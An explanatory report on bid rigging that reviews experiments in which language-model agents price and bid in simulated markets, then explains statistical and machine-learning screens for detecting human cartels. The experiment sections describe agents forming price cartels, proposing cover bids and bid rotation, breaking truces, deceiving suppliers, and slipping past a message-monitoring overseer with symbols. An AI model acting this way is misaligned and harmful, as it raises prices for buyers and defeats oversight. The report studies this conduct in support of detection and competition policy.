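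The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Keppo and colleagues weakened coordination by changing a seller's goals or the data it could see, and their one test of different models barely changed the price. Lee gave every seller the same instructions and data and changed only the model, which sometimes raised the price and sometimes lowered it. Lee also describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which two firms chose quantities instead of prices. Pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, the average trade price was 91.44 with GPT-4.1 sellers, 88.63 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers and 89.37 with a mixture, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

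The market with all four models is the best evidence that variety can help buyers. Half of its 20 runs ended near the competitive profit, and its average price was the lowest in the table. It had only one Gemini firm, and the three rivals could pull down that firm's high opening price. A tender where every bidder runs a different model might therefore be safer than one split evenly between two models, but one combination of four cheap models is weak evidence for a general rule.

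### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues report that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. These percentages all use 1.47 as the competitive price, which is correct only for two sellers. The same demand formula gives a lower competitive price with more sellers, as the following table shows.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Share of the gap covered |
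|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 26% |

Prices still fall once there are more than three sellers, but five sellers charged about 15% more than the competitive price, rather than 3%. The true figure may be higher, because prices in the five-seller markets never settled and the table gives the lowest price in the final round. In the Exeter experiment, groups of four students who did not communicate ended up pricing close to cost. That comparison makes the students look more competitive, though, because their customers all bought from the cheapest seller, as a tendering authority does.

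With three sellers, the agents charged exactly the monopoly price, which is also a round number, 2.00. They may have worked out the most profitable price, or they may have just found 2.00 an obvious number to agree on.

### Telling agents to be impatient, or not to collude

Two short-sighted agents charged the competitive price, as theory predicts for sellers that don't care about later rounds. Fish and colleagues' vaguer instruction to prefer earlier profit had hardly changed prices, so a prompt may need to give an explicit discount factor to affect them.

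However, OpenAI's newer GPT-5-mini was much less precise when Keppo and colleagues repeated some pairings five times each with it. Two patient agents charged 2.31, 57% above the competitive price but well above the monopoly price too. According to the demand formula, this earns them only about 7% more than competing would. Two short-sighted agents charged 1.05, although a seller that cared only about today's profit should charge 1.47. With a unit cost of 1, they earned about a tenth of the competitive profit. GPT-5-mini seems to have treated the discount factor as a cue to price high or low and overshot in both directions. Differences between the sellers also mattered less with this model. Prices stayed 36% above the competitive level when one agent was short-sighted and 42% above it when one lacked data.

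Keppo and colleagues then told the GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, and the price charged by two patient agents fell from 2.31 to 1.04. That price left almost no profit, so a supplier would not keep the instruction, and Keppo and colleagues doubt that an authority could verify whether firms were using one. A firm could also keep a ban in its prompt to appear compliant and reword everything else until its margins recovered.

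Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues got the opposite result. In Lee's summary, prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but an external system that enforced the rules did. GPT-5-mini took part in both experiments, so the choice of model doesn't obviously explain the difference, though the type of market might. An agent told not to collude can comply by lowering its price, but it may not classify producing less of one product as collusion.

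### When agents can talk

Collusion is no longer tacit once agents exchange and accept proposals. If one agent suggests a minimum price and its rivals reply that they will respect it, they have done what members of a bidding ring do, even if no person wrote or read the messages. Experiments that let agents exchange messages therefore show how readily software forms something close to an agreement.

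*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes the example closest to sealed bidding, a market in which three buyers and three sellers with different private values submitted sealed bids for eight rounds and could message each other. Their instructions were to maximise profit and didn't suggest any use for the messages. OpenAI's o3 model read the logs and scored the agents' conduct for illegality out of 10. Among the 13 models tested, the share of games scoring at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4.

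Some messages describe familiar methods of bid rigging. One o4-mini agent said it would ask for 79 and told a rival to ask for 80 or more so that the rival would lose, which is a cover bid. It also promised to swap places in the next round, which is bid rotation.

But the scores are a rough measure. When the experimenters blocked messages between sellers, o3 still gave scores of 9 or 10 to some agents that had privately agreed on a price with a buyer, which would be ordinary bargaining in many markets. The inquiry also doesn't report how much the messages raised prices, so a high score could reflect a proposal that rivals ignored.

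*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* measured prices in a market where five buyers valued each lot of metal at $100 and five sellers, all run by GPT-4.1, had a cost of $80, which made $90 the competitive price. Over 10 sessions of 30 rounds, the average trade price was $90.52 when sellers could message each other and $87.71 when they couldn't, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Messages led sellers to ask for higher and more similar prices, but their average total profit was lower, at $451 instead of $613. These averages imply that they sold only about half as many lots, because buyers refused the higher prices. A public authority that needs a road repaired is less able to refuse, although it can reject every bid and start again.

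In the same experiment, the researchers tested monitoring by warning the sellers that an overseer was reading their messages. If the overseer found strong evidence of collusion, the software cut all later messages to five characters. The average trade price fell to $86.24, although some agents kept sending symbols such as arrows. In other sessions, a message from the chief executive told the sellers that management was tracking their average price and would decommission any agent with poor margins. The price rose to about $96, and adding the overseer made no real difference. The executive's message rewarded high prices more than high profits, so the agents may have been following orders as much as colluding.

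Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes pricing games with three to eight agents that all had the same costs. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, while those without one still matched each other's prices to the penny using a public list. Anthropic calls both cases collusion, but it doesn't report price levels, and identical sellers would also match to the penny if competition had driven prices down to cost. In another experiment, agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma all chose the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, so using the same model can make agents act alike without making them cooperate.

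Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, has run the longest of these contests. In its Vending-Bench Arena, agents operate competing vending machines for a simulated year and can email each other. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel there. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs in which Claude Fable 5 competed against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in ten.

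In a later contest, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 emailed each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three were buying drinks for $1.50. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol persuaded the others to sell for no less than $2.15 and then cut its own price to $2.14. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces over all the runs, while Sol broke two and Kimi one. Opus 5 once noted that price fixing could break US antitrust law, but later moved towards similar coordination.

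The students in Exeter used one minute of talk to reach high prices that often lasted. Language-model agents propose deals quickly but seem less reliable about keeping them, and in a tender, underbidding by one cent would win the whole contract. Their behavior also changes from one release to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) found no collusion among those three models in four games, though all three deceived their suppliers.

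### How a real tender compares

Few tenders repeat often enough to match these experiments. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, pairs of patient sellers met the stopping rule after 195 rounds on average, so their prices had settled after about 95 rounds, or eight years of monthly tenders. Four sellers needed about 440 rounds, or 37 years. Most of Lee's markets settled within 30 rounds, which is two and a half years of monthly tenders or seven months of weekly ones.

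However, a supplier's agent could read years of published bids before making its first one. Several of Lee's models mostly stayed at whatever price the market had reached, so agents might also keep prices at the level human bidders had set. Doing so would be harmless if the earlier bidding was competitive, but buyers would keep overpaying if it was rigged. This remains a guess, because none of these experiments gave agents a record of human bids.

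Staying at the same price is also harder when the contracts differ from round to round. Lee's agents could repeat 2.10 every round because nothing else changed. A contractor bidding on a bridge after a car park has to convert its rivals' old bids to a comparable measure, such as a percentage of the buyer's published estimate. If the buyer publishes no estimate, each agent would have to make its own, and two agents could easily disagree about whether a bid was high or low.

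How closely a real tender matches the experiments on patience, information and messages depends on how suppliers set up their agents and how buyers run the tender. A tool designed to recommend the most profitable bid for the current tender ignores later ones, whereas an instruction to maximise long-run profit resembles the patient agents' prompt. US bid openings give every supplier the same data, while European notices disclose less, so one supplier can more easily know more than another. Sealed bidding itself gives agents no way to communicate, but a general-purpose agent that can email a rival about subcontracting could also use email to coordinate bids, even if its owner didn't intend that.

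Hidden costs are probably the largest difference, because an agent that can't see its rival's costs can mistake an honest low bid for an undercut. Keppo and colleagues' condition for two sellers accounts for unnoticed undercuts, but not for false alarms of this kind. If honest low bids appeared in one tender out of ten and the other agent retaliated against each one, the high price would last ten tenders on average.

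## What marks did prosecuted rings leave in their bids?

Past rings have mostly revealed themselves through the losing bids they arranged and the way they picked winners. High prices are harder to recognise, because an outsider rarely knows what a competitive bid would have been. On Long Island, costs did not explain how a ring's losing bids ranked. In the Swiss canton of Ticino, losing bids bunched together a few percent above the winner's. In Japan, the lowest bidder tended to stay lowest when everyone had to bid again. Economists have used these patterns to build screens, statistical tests that pick out tenders or firms for investigation.

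### Losing bids that ignore costs

A paving firm should bid higher if it has to haul asphalt a long way or its crews are already busy. Porter and Zona (1993), in *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, used this link between costs and bids to study state highway contracts on Long Island, New York. Several members of a bidding ring bid on most jobs. One bid seriously, and the others submitted higher cover bids.

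The test rests on the idea that the costs that decide who wins should also decide who comes second. Suppose that distance and spare capacity give three firms chances of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 of being the lowest bidder. If the first firm wins, the second should beat the third two times out of three. More generally, a firm i with cost measures zᵢ is the lowest bidder with probability

exp(βzᵢ) / [exp(βz₁) + exp(βz₂) + … + exp(βzₙ)],

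where β says how much each cost measure matters. As Bajari and Ye (2003) explain in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, Porter and Zona estimated β once from the identity of the lowest bidder and once from the ranking of all the bidders. Under competition, the two estimates should agree. In a ring, a member that means to lose can pick any number above the winner's, so its costs need not affect whether it comes second or fifth.

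Both the bids of firms outside the ring and the ranking of those bids followed costs, but the ranking of the ring's higher bids did not. Porter and Zona could make this comparison only because some firms had stayed out of the scheme. A buyer that checked only winning bids might have found nothing odd, because when a ring gives each job to its lowest-cost member, the winners have plausible cost advantages.

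### Lower bids for longer trips

In 1993, executives of two dairies confessed that they and their competitors had rigged bids for public school milk contracts in southwestern Ohio, according to the Ohio Attorney General's *Case Study* (2015). The scheme was based on which dairy already supplied each school district. In *Ohio School Milk Markets*, Porter and Zona (1999) compared 1980s bids from a group of Cincinnati dairies with those from a control group.

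Some of the suspected dairies bid less for districts farther from their plants, although hauling milk farther costs more. In *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning*, Harrington and Imhof attribute this pattern to the dairies colluding on nearby contracts but competing with outsiders for distant ones. Porter and Zona estimated that collusion raised prices by about 6.5% on average, roughly the cost of shipping the milk 50 miles. Suppose a dairy's competitive bid would be 100 for a district next door and 106.5 for one 50 miles away. If the ring raises the local bid to 112, the dairy charges less for the distant district.

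This mark appears only because the ring raised prices in some places and not others. A ring that added 12% to every bid would have left the usual relationship between bids and distance intact. A dairy might also charge more near its plant without any agreement, because it has few rivals there. A control group helps to rule this out, since other dairies also have home territories.

### Ticino's bunched losing bids

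*Simple Statistical Screens to Detect Bid Rigging* (Imhof, 2017) describes a ring with written rules that included every road construction firm in Ticino from January 1999 to March 2005. Members had to attend a weekly meeting and announce new contracts. They allocated each contract mainly according to who had free capacity, but also considered location and specialisation, and voted if they disagreed. The chosen firm then revealed its price, and members agreed on the winning bid and the cover bids. Members had to bid in every public tender. They did not pay each other, so firms received later contracts as their reward for losing. Prices fell by 25% to 30% when the ring ended.

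Imhof tested several screens that need only the bids. Two of them are

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of all bids / mean of all bids

and

relative gap = (second-lowest bid − lowest bid) / standard deviation of the losing bids.

(Imhof calls the second one the relative distance.) The following example applies both to two invented tenders with five bids each.

| | Competing suppliers | Ring |
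|---|---|---|
| Bids | 100, 106, 109, 115, 120 | 118, 124, 125, 125.5, 126 |
| Mean of all bids | 110 | 123.7 |
| Standard deviation of all bids | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| **Coefficient of variation** | **7.1%** | **2.6%** |
| Gap between the two lowest bids | 6 | 6 |
| Standard deviation of losing bids | 6.2 | 0.85 |
| **Relative gap** | **1.0** | **7.0** |

The two lowest bids are 6 apart in both tenders. The relative gap is seven times as large in the ring's tender only because its losing bids are closer together. As a percentage of the winning bid, the gap falls from 6.0% to 5.1%, so a buyer that watched only the two lowest bids could miss the change.

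Imhof's data cover 334 tenders and 2,179 bids from 1995 to April 2006. The table below gives medians and adds skewness, which is negative when a few low bids are separated from a cluster of higher ones. In the invented tenders, skewness is about 0.1 for the competing suppliers and −2.0 for the ring.

| Period | Tenders | Coefficient of variation | Relative gap | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–1997 | 75 | 3.95% | 2.05 | −1.25 |
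| 1998, price war | 36 | 9.15% | 0.46 | −0.49 |
| January 1999 to March 2005, ring | 183 | 3.13% | 3.08 | −1.29 |
| April 2005 to April 2006 | 40 | 8.10% | 0.62 | 0.37 |

The statistics changed when the ring started and changed back when it ended. The price war of 1998 is a useful second comparison, because the year after a ring collapses may not be typical of competition. The coefficient of variation and the relative gap in 1998 did not differ significantly from their values after the collapse. Imhof suggests that firms rigged only some contracts between 1995 and 1997, which fits the ring's long history and its weaker discipline in those years. But this suggestion is based largely on the screens, so those years can't also be evidence that the screens work.

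Imhof gives several reasons for this spacing. A buyer may also consider quality and timing, so a designated winner that is only a few francs cheaper might still lose the contract. Witnesses in Swiss cases described a cushion of 3% to 5% between the two lowest bids. In Ticino, many of the ring's tenders had gaps of about 5%, and very few had gaps below 2.5%. The losers don't want to look expensive, and calculating an accurate bid for a job they won't get wastes time. It is easier to add a little to the winner's price, and if they all do so, their bids end up close together. Aaltio, Buri and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern of clustered bids and an isolated winner in two Nordic asphalt cartels.

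Another of Imhof's screens tracks pairs of firms across many tenders. It rescales each bid to

(bid − lowest bid) / (highest bid − lowest bid),

so the winner scores 0 and the highest bidder scores 1. In the invented competitive tender, the scores are 0, 0.30, 0.45, 0.75 and 1, while in the ring's tender they are 0, 0.75, 0.88, 0.94 and 1. Two competing firms should sometimes both score below 0.5. During the Ticino ring, this hardly ever happened, and the pattern was the same for every firm. Each one won some contracts and otherwise bid well above the winner. A single firm with unusually low costs could explain a large gap in the tenders that it won, but it is much less plausible that every firm had a similar cost advantage exactly when its turn came.

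The high prices were less obvious. Engineers' cost estimates had gradually risen with the ring's bids, so a member's price could look normal next to the official estimate. After the ring collapsed, bids came in 25% to 30% below those estimates. Comparing regions was more informative, because road construction prices kept rising in Ticino in 2002 while they fell in the rest of Switzerland.

### What costs leave unexplained

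The spacing screens ignore differences in cost, which can also make bids bunch together or spread out. Bajari and Ye instead predict each bid from what is publicly known about costs and then examine the residual bid, the part left over. In their study, the prediction depends on a firm's distance from the job, how much of its capacity is in use, its experience in the state, and the location and free capacity of its rivals. It also allows for differences between contracts and between the larger firms. Written out, this is

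bid / engineer's estimate = predicted part + residual bid.

Their first condition for competition is conditional independence. Once the prediction has accounted for public information about costs, one firm's residual bids should tell us nothing about another's. If r is the correlation between two firms' residual bids over n shared tenders, the test statistic is

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] × √(n − 3).

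For independent bids, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time.

The second condition is exchangeability. If two firms swapped locations, workloads and other cost factors, their bids should swap too. In the regression, firm i's coefficient on each cost factor k must therefore equal firm j's:

βᵢₖ = βⱼₖ for every k.

A ring can violate this condition because its members compete less aggressively with each other than with outsiders. The same change in rivals' costs then affects a member's bid differently depending on whether those rivals are in the ring.

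Bajari and Ye applied both tests to bids for highway seal coating in Minnesota and the Dakotas between 1994 and 1998. The industry had a history of bid rigging, and the owner of its largest firm had gone to prison for it in the 1980s. Four of 23 pairs of firms failed the independence test, when about one would fail by chance. The most striking pair had a correlation of −0.52 over 67 shared tenders (z = −4.7). When one firm bid unusually high, the other tended to bid unusually low, as they might if they took turns bidding high to let the other win. A different pair failed the exchangeability test.

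These results still didn't establish collusion. Bajari and Ye asked two experienced owner-operators what profit margins were realistic, and estimated the margins that each explanation implied. The collusive explanations required margins well above what the two considered plausible, so Bajari and Ye found competition far more likely. But the experts worked in the industry, so they may have had an interest in describing margins as modest.

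A model that omits a cost can produce the same failures. In Bajari and Ye's first estimates, many pairs of firms failed the tests. Contractors suggested that the model left out firms' familiarity with state regulations, and adding a measure of experience in each state removed many of the failures. Without that advice, an investigator might have accused firms of colluding when they were competing.

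The tests can also miss real rings. In *Econometric Tests to Detect Bid-rigging Cartels*, Imhof (2017) applied them to Ticino, where every pair of firms was colluding, yet 89% of the pairs passed the independence test and 68% passed the exchangeability test. Bids during the ring rose with distance and with the share of a firm's capacity in use, much as they would under competition. On Long Island, by contrast, the ranking of the cover bids did not depend on costs.

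The ring's rules probably explain the difference. Members had to work out their own bids before each meeting and be able to justify every item in a cover bid. A member whose calculated price was too low could inflate it, and the resulting cover bid would still reflect its costs. The independence test worked better when Imhof used only tenders where one firm in the pair won and the other covered for it, with 69% of pairs failing. However, an investigator who doesn't already know about the ring can't tell a cover bid from an ordinary losing bid.

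### Too few near misses

If suppliers bid independently, some should lose by a tiny amount. Harrington and Imhof describe work by Chassang, Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner on thousands of Japanese public auctions, mostly for construction, in which surprisingly few did. For each bidder, the researchers calculated

x = (its bid − the lowest rival bid) / the maximum allowed bid.

Dividing by the maximum makes large and small contracts comparable. x is negative for the winner and positive for every loser. The most common value was about 0.02, which means the bidder lost by 2% of the maximum. Values very close to zero on either side were rare.

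In a market where the lowest losing bid is rarely close to the winning bid, winners could increase their expected profit by bidding higher. Suppose a supplier with a cost of 80 bids 90 and has a 40% chance of winning, so its expected profit is 4. Bidding 91 would increase its profit to 11 if it won, but it would now lose if the lowest rival bid were between 90 and 91. If the chance of that is p, the expected profit from bidding 91 is 11 × (0.40 − p), which is more than 4 whenever p is below about 3.6%.

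The general condition for a competitive bid b by a supplier with cost c is

(b − c) × g(b) = 1 − G(b).

G(b) is the probability that the lowest rival bid is below b, and g(b) is the density of that bid at b, or roughly how often it lands there. The left-hand side is the expected loss from being undercut, and the right-hand side is the benefit of raising the bid slightly. If g(b) is close to zero, the two sides can't balance unless the supplier is almost certain to lose anyway.

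A ring has a reason to forgo this extra profit. The designated winner tells the others its price, and they bid clearly above it so that none of them wins by accident. These cover bids leave the mark, and detecting it doesn't require an estimate of any firm's costs. Competing firms could leave the same mark if they didn't realise how rarely anyone lost by a small margin, but that is harder to believe over thousands of auctions.

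### Who wins when bids nearly tie

Japan's national government holds a second round of bidding when every first bid exceeds its secret maximum price. Kawai and Nakabayashi (2022), in *Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, used these second rounds to find firms whose bids were inconsistent with competition. They studied about 42,000 construction auctions worth about $40 billion in total.

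Suppose the two lowest bids in the first round are 100.0 and 100.1. If the firms are competing, such a small difference barely helps predict which of them will bid lower in the second round. As the first-round gap shrinks to zero, the probability that the same firm stays ahead should approach one half. Across ten unrelated auctions with nearly tied first rounds, the chance that the first-round leader stays ahead every time is then only about 0.1%. In a ring, the leader stays ahead because the members have already decided that it will win.

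Looking only at near ties also addresses the most obvious innocent explanation, that the same firm bids lowest in both rounds because its costs are much lower. Such a firm would usually lead the first round by a clear margin. The order of the second- and third-lowest bidders is a further check. If lasting cost differences kept the lowest bidder ahead, they should also keep the second-lowest ahead of the third, whereas cover bidders have no particular reason to keep their order.

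Kawai and Nakabayashi identified more than 1,000 suspect firms, which had won about 15,000 of the projects. They identified these firms through statistical analysis of bids, not from convictions. In an earlier version of the study, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2014) linked about 1,000 firms to only 7,600 projects, close to a fifth of the sample. The estimated extent of collusion therefore seems to depend a good deal on the details of the analysis.

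In a separate paper, Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2022) apply similar reasoning to incumbency and bid rotation in Ohio's milk auctions and in Japanese municipal auctions. An incumbent may keep winning because it has lower costs. But if it is one of the two lowest bidders in 100 tenders, and those two bids are nearly equal each time, any cost advantage is already reflected in its bids, so it should win about 50 of them. In formula terms, the test statistic is

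D = share of incumbents among narrow winners − share of incumbents among narrow losers,

and under competition it approaches zero as the bids get closer. To test for rotation, an investigator can replace incumbency with the time since a firm's last win.

This test and the search for missing near misses complement each other. A ring that leaves a clear gap between the winning bid and the cover bids will have few near ties to examine, but it will also have suspiciously few near misses. If it closes the gap, the designated firm will win too many of the resulting near ties.

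Rotation can also show up in the order of wins. In *Collusion in Repeated Procurement Auction*, Ishii (2006) studied paving contracts in Ibaraki, a city in Osaka prefecture. The ring tended to choose a firm that had waited a long time since its last win and had won relatively little work. Competing firms can take turns too, because a contractor that has just won a large job has less spare capacity and bids higher on the next one. But the Ibaraki prices also switched abruptly between two levels. Harrington and Imhof, drawing on Ishii's work, report that the winning bid was between 91% and 95% of the maximum allowed bid in 123 of 139 tenders, and exactly at the minimum in the other 16. Ishii attributes these price wars to firms outside the ring taking part.

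Some buyers don't publish losing bids, but records of who took part and who won can still reveal a ring's choices. In *Recurrent losers*, Villamil and Kertész (2026) look for firms that win unusually often when a particular competitor also bids. They assume that all bidders in a tender are equally likely to win, and calculate the probability that a firm would win at least as many tenders as it did. If firm B meets firm A in ten tenders with four bidders each and wins seven, that probability is about 0.4%.

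The method found 8,728 such relationships in 200,065 public works contracts in the Philippines. Two of the three district offices that investigators had referred for bid rigging were among the twelve with the highest share of suspicious tenders in 2023–2025. But the calculation treats all firms as equally competitive. If lower costs gave firm B a 50% chance in each tender, it would win at least seven of the ten about 17% of the time. Villamil and Kertész therefore present the results as a guide to where to investigate.

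The OECD's *Data screening tools in competition investigations* (2022) lists repeated subcontracting to losing bidders as a warning sign, because a ring may use subcontracts to pay its losers.

### Separating the causes

The table below sorts the marks by the part of the scheme that produces them.

| Mark | Main cause | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Prices well above those in similar places | High prices | Higher local costs |
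| Bids that fall with distance | High prices, near home only | Few rivals near the plant |
| Low coefficient of variation | Mostly cover bids, partly high prices | Very similar costs |
| Large relative gap | Cover bids | One firm with much lower costs |
| Ranking of losing bids unrelated to cost | Cover bids | Costs that the investigator can't see |
| Correlated residual bids | Cover bids | A missing cost factor |
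| Failure of exchangeability | High prices among members, or cover bids | A missing cost factor |
| Too few near misses | Cover bids | Bidders who misjudge their rivals |
| Same firm lowest again after a near tie | Choice of winner | Chance, if there are few cases |
| Incumbent wins most near ties | Choice of winner | Chance, if there are few cases |
| Firms win in turn | Choice of winner | Recent winners are busy |
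| One firm keeps losing to another | Choice of winner, with cover bids | Lasting cost differences |

A ring can lower the coefficient of variation by raising the mean bid or by reducing the spread. Prices in Ticino fell by 25% to 30% after the ring ended, so if the firms had only raised every bid by the same number of francs, the median coefficient would have been about 6% during the ring, compared with 8.1% afterwards. It was actually 3.1%, so higher prices alone account for less than half of the difference.

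If a ring instead raises every bid by the same percentage, the spacing screens won't detect it. Multiplying the competitive bids in the example by 1.18 gives 118, 125.1, 128.6, 135.7 and 141.6. The buyer pays 18% more, but the coefficient of variation is still 7.1% and the relative gap is still 1.0. Bajari and Ye show that a ring of all the bidders could also pass their tests this way, for example if each firm submits 1.1 times its competitive bid.

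They knew of no documented ring that had deliberately done this, and there are practical obstacles. Imhof points out that the highest bids might look absurd to the buyer. In the example, the top bid would be 141.6, while the ring with bunched bids never had to go above 126. Each member would also have to report its competitive bid honestly, although understating it would win more contracts. And since the cheapest firm would always win, a ring without side payments could not guarantee the others their turns.

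A ring can adjust its methods once it knows what investigators look for. Kawai and Nakabayashi found that bidding patterns in Japan changed after they disclosed information in an intervention. Their findings suggest that the firms kept colluding and hid the evidence.

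## How accurate are the screens, and how have authorities used them?

Machine-learning screens classify about 84% of contracts correctly when trained on other contracts won by the same cartels. Accuracy falls to about 70% in a country they weren't trained on, which is not much better than assuming that every contract is honest. Most tenders probably are honest, so most flags are likely to be false alarms. Authorities have still built successful cases by treating a flag as a reason to investigate.

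### Learning from known cartels

A single screen, such as a low coefficient of variation, catches only some rings. Researchers use machine learning to combine several screens. They take tenders from markets where an authority has proved collusion, label those from the cartel period as rigged and the rest as competitive, and calculate the screens for each one. An algorithm then searches for combinations of screen values that distinguish rigged tenders from competitive ones. A random forest, for example, builds hundreds of decision trees, each a series of tests such as whether the coefficient of variation is below 4%, and combines their results. To measure accuracy, the researchers hold back some of the labelled tenders from training and count how many the algorithm classifies correctly.

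Much of this work started with Huber and Imhof's *Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels* (2019). Its method correctly classified 84% of tenders when every bidder belonged to the cartel, according to *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (Imhof, Viklund and Huber, 2025). In later research, accuracy dropped to between 61% and 77% when outsiders also bid.

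One outside bidder can be enough to hide a ring's bidding pattern. In the earlier invented example, the ring bids 118, 124, 125, 125.5 and 126. If an outsider adds a losing bid of 135, the coefficient of variation rises from 2.6% to 4.3%, and the relative gap falls from 7.0 to 1.3. The competing suppliers in that example had a relative gap of 1.0, so the ring's tender looks fairly normal on this measure.

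### New cartels and new countries

In *Public procurement cartels*, Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues (2025) ran the widest test so far, covering 73 proven cartels from Bulgaria, France, Hungary, Latvia, Portugal, Spain and Sweden. They labelled a contract as rigged if a convicted firm won it during the cartel period (6,548 contracts) and as honest if the same firm won it afterwards (9,068 contracts). Most of these countries don't publish losing bids, so the model couldn't use the gaps between bids. It relied on indicators such as the number of bids, the price relative to the buyer's estimate, subcontracting, and how many buyers a firm supplied.

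The table gives the results for their random forest. The AUC in the third column is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen rigged contract higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the researchers held back | Accuracy | AUC | Honest contracts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some contracts from each cartel | 84% | 0.90 | 12% |
| Whole cartels | 72% | 0.66 | 43% |
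| Whole countries | 69% | 0.58 | 20% |

Accuracy rose to between 93% and 97% when models were trained and tested on a single cartel. That is useful to an authority that has already found a cartel and wants to know which other contracts it rigged. An authority looking for an unknown cartel has to rely on a model trained without data on it, and accuracy is much less impressive in that case. Calling every contract honest would be right 63% of the time on average across the seven countries, weighting each country equally.

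Imhof and colleagues got better results by analysing related tenders together. Their model links tenders that share many bidders and took place around the same time. If firms A to E bid in one tender and firms B to F in another, the two tenders share four of six firms, which gives a similarity of 0.67. The screens for each tender then affect how the model classifies the tenders linked to it, so one unusual tender matters less if the same firms' other tenders look rigged.

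They trained this model on seven markets in Switzerland and Okinawa, Japan, and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until they had held out each market once. Average accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 76.3% for an older method that considered each tender separately. But the 91.4% figure is optimistic, because the researchers tried many combinations of technical settings, some of which averaged only 79%, and chose the one that performed best on the held-out markets.

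The held-out markets weren't entirely new to the model either. When it classified tenders from one Okinawan market, it had already been trained on three others in the same region, with some of the same firms. Imhof and colleagues ran a harder test by adding one market each from Brazil, Finland and Sweden. The average across all 11 markets was still 84.4%, but accuracy was only 69% in Brazil, 73% in Finland and 71% in Sweden. In Brazil, calling every tender competitive would have been right 68% of the time. The accuracies in these three countries are close to those that Fazekas and colleagues found for unseen countries, although the two studies used different data and methods.

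Screens lose accuracy partly because rings work in different ways. A ring that suppresses bids leaves few bids, while one that relies on cover bids may leave many. Fazekas and colleagues' model associated both very low and very high numbers of bids with collusion. In the Ohio milk market, rigging had little effect on how bids were spaced, and Imhof and colleagues' model performed poorly there.

Normal bidding also differs between markets. The Okinawan tenders attracted 11 to 16 bids on average and the Swiss ones four to seven, so a spread that looks suspicious in one place may be ordinary in the other. Record-keeping differs too. Fazekas and colleagues had no estimated prices for Sweden, so the model couldn't use relative price there.

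A screen can also score well by detecting something other than collusion. Genicolo-Martins and Azevedo, in *Screening for Bid Rigging with Frequent Losers in Public Procurement*, looked for firms in São Paulo that bid unusually often and never won. Their screen identified firms linked to the competition authority's cases with an AUC of 0.94. Among firms that bid about equally often, the AUC was only 0.54, so most of the screen's apparent success came from identifying firms that bid often.

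### The cartels that nobody caught

All of these tests use cartels that an authority has already found. The CMA, the UK's competition authority, cites research in *Rigged bids, real costs* (2026) suggesting that authorities discover fewer than one cartel in five. If the others are more careful, a screen that learns from the known ones will miss more of them, and testing it on other known cartels won't reveal the problem. Suppose half of all cartels are careless and half are careful, and a screen catches 84% of the careless ones but 20% of the careful ones. If authorities have only caught careless cartels, the screen will appear to catch 84% of all cartels when it really catches 52%.

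Fazekas and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also recommend adding the results of new investigations to the training data, which would help a model detect rings that change their methods. But if the authority uses the model's scores to choose what to investigate, the new examples will mostly resemble the old ones. Random checks of low-scoring tenders, or cases that begin with a whistleblower, would be more likely to add examples of rings the model currently misses.

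The labels contain errors too. A convicted firm may have won some contracts honestly during the cartel period, and may have kept colluding after an investigation began. Its prices may also have stayed high without further contact, as they did in the Exeter experiment. For three of the four Okinawan markets, no authority had formally established collusion, and part of the evidence for calling them rigged came from an earlier machine-learning screen. A new model may score well in those markets partly because it reproduces the earlier screen's results.

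### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose that an authority screens 1,000 tenders, of which 50 are rigged, and that the screen is right 84% of the time on both kinds. It flags 42 of the 50 rigged tenders. It also flags 16% of the 950 honest ones, which is another 152. Only 42 of its 194 flags are correct, or about 22%. In general,

share of flags that are correct = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f],

where p is the share of tenders that are rigged, d is the share of rigged tenders that the screen detects, and f is the share of honest tenders that it wrongly flags.

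This is consistent with Fazekas and colleagues' finding that about 80% of their model's flags were correct. About 40% of the contracts in their test were rigged, so there were fewer unrigged contracts to flag by mistake. Nobody knows the true share in ordinary procurement. The CMA assumes that rigging affects 2% of UK public procurement spending, with 5% as a higher estimate. The table below applies those rates to the number of tenders.

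| Screen | 40% rigged | 5% rigged | 2% rigged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 97% of the time on both kinds | 96% | 63% | 40% |
| Right 84% of the time on both kinds | 78% | 22% | 10% |
| As accurate as Imhof and colleagues' model in Finland | 63% | 12% | 5% |

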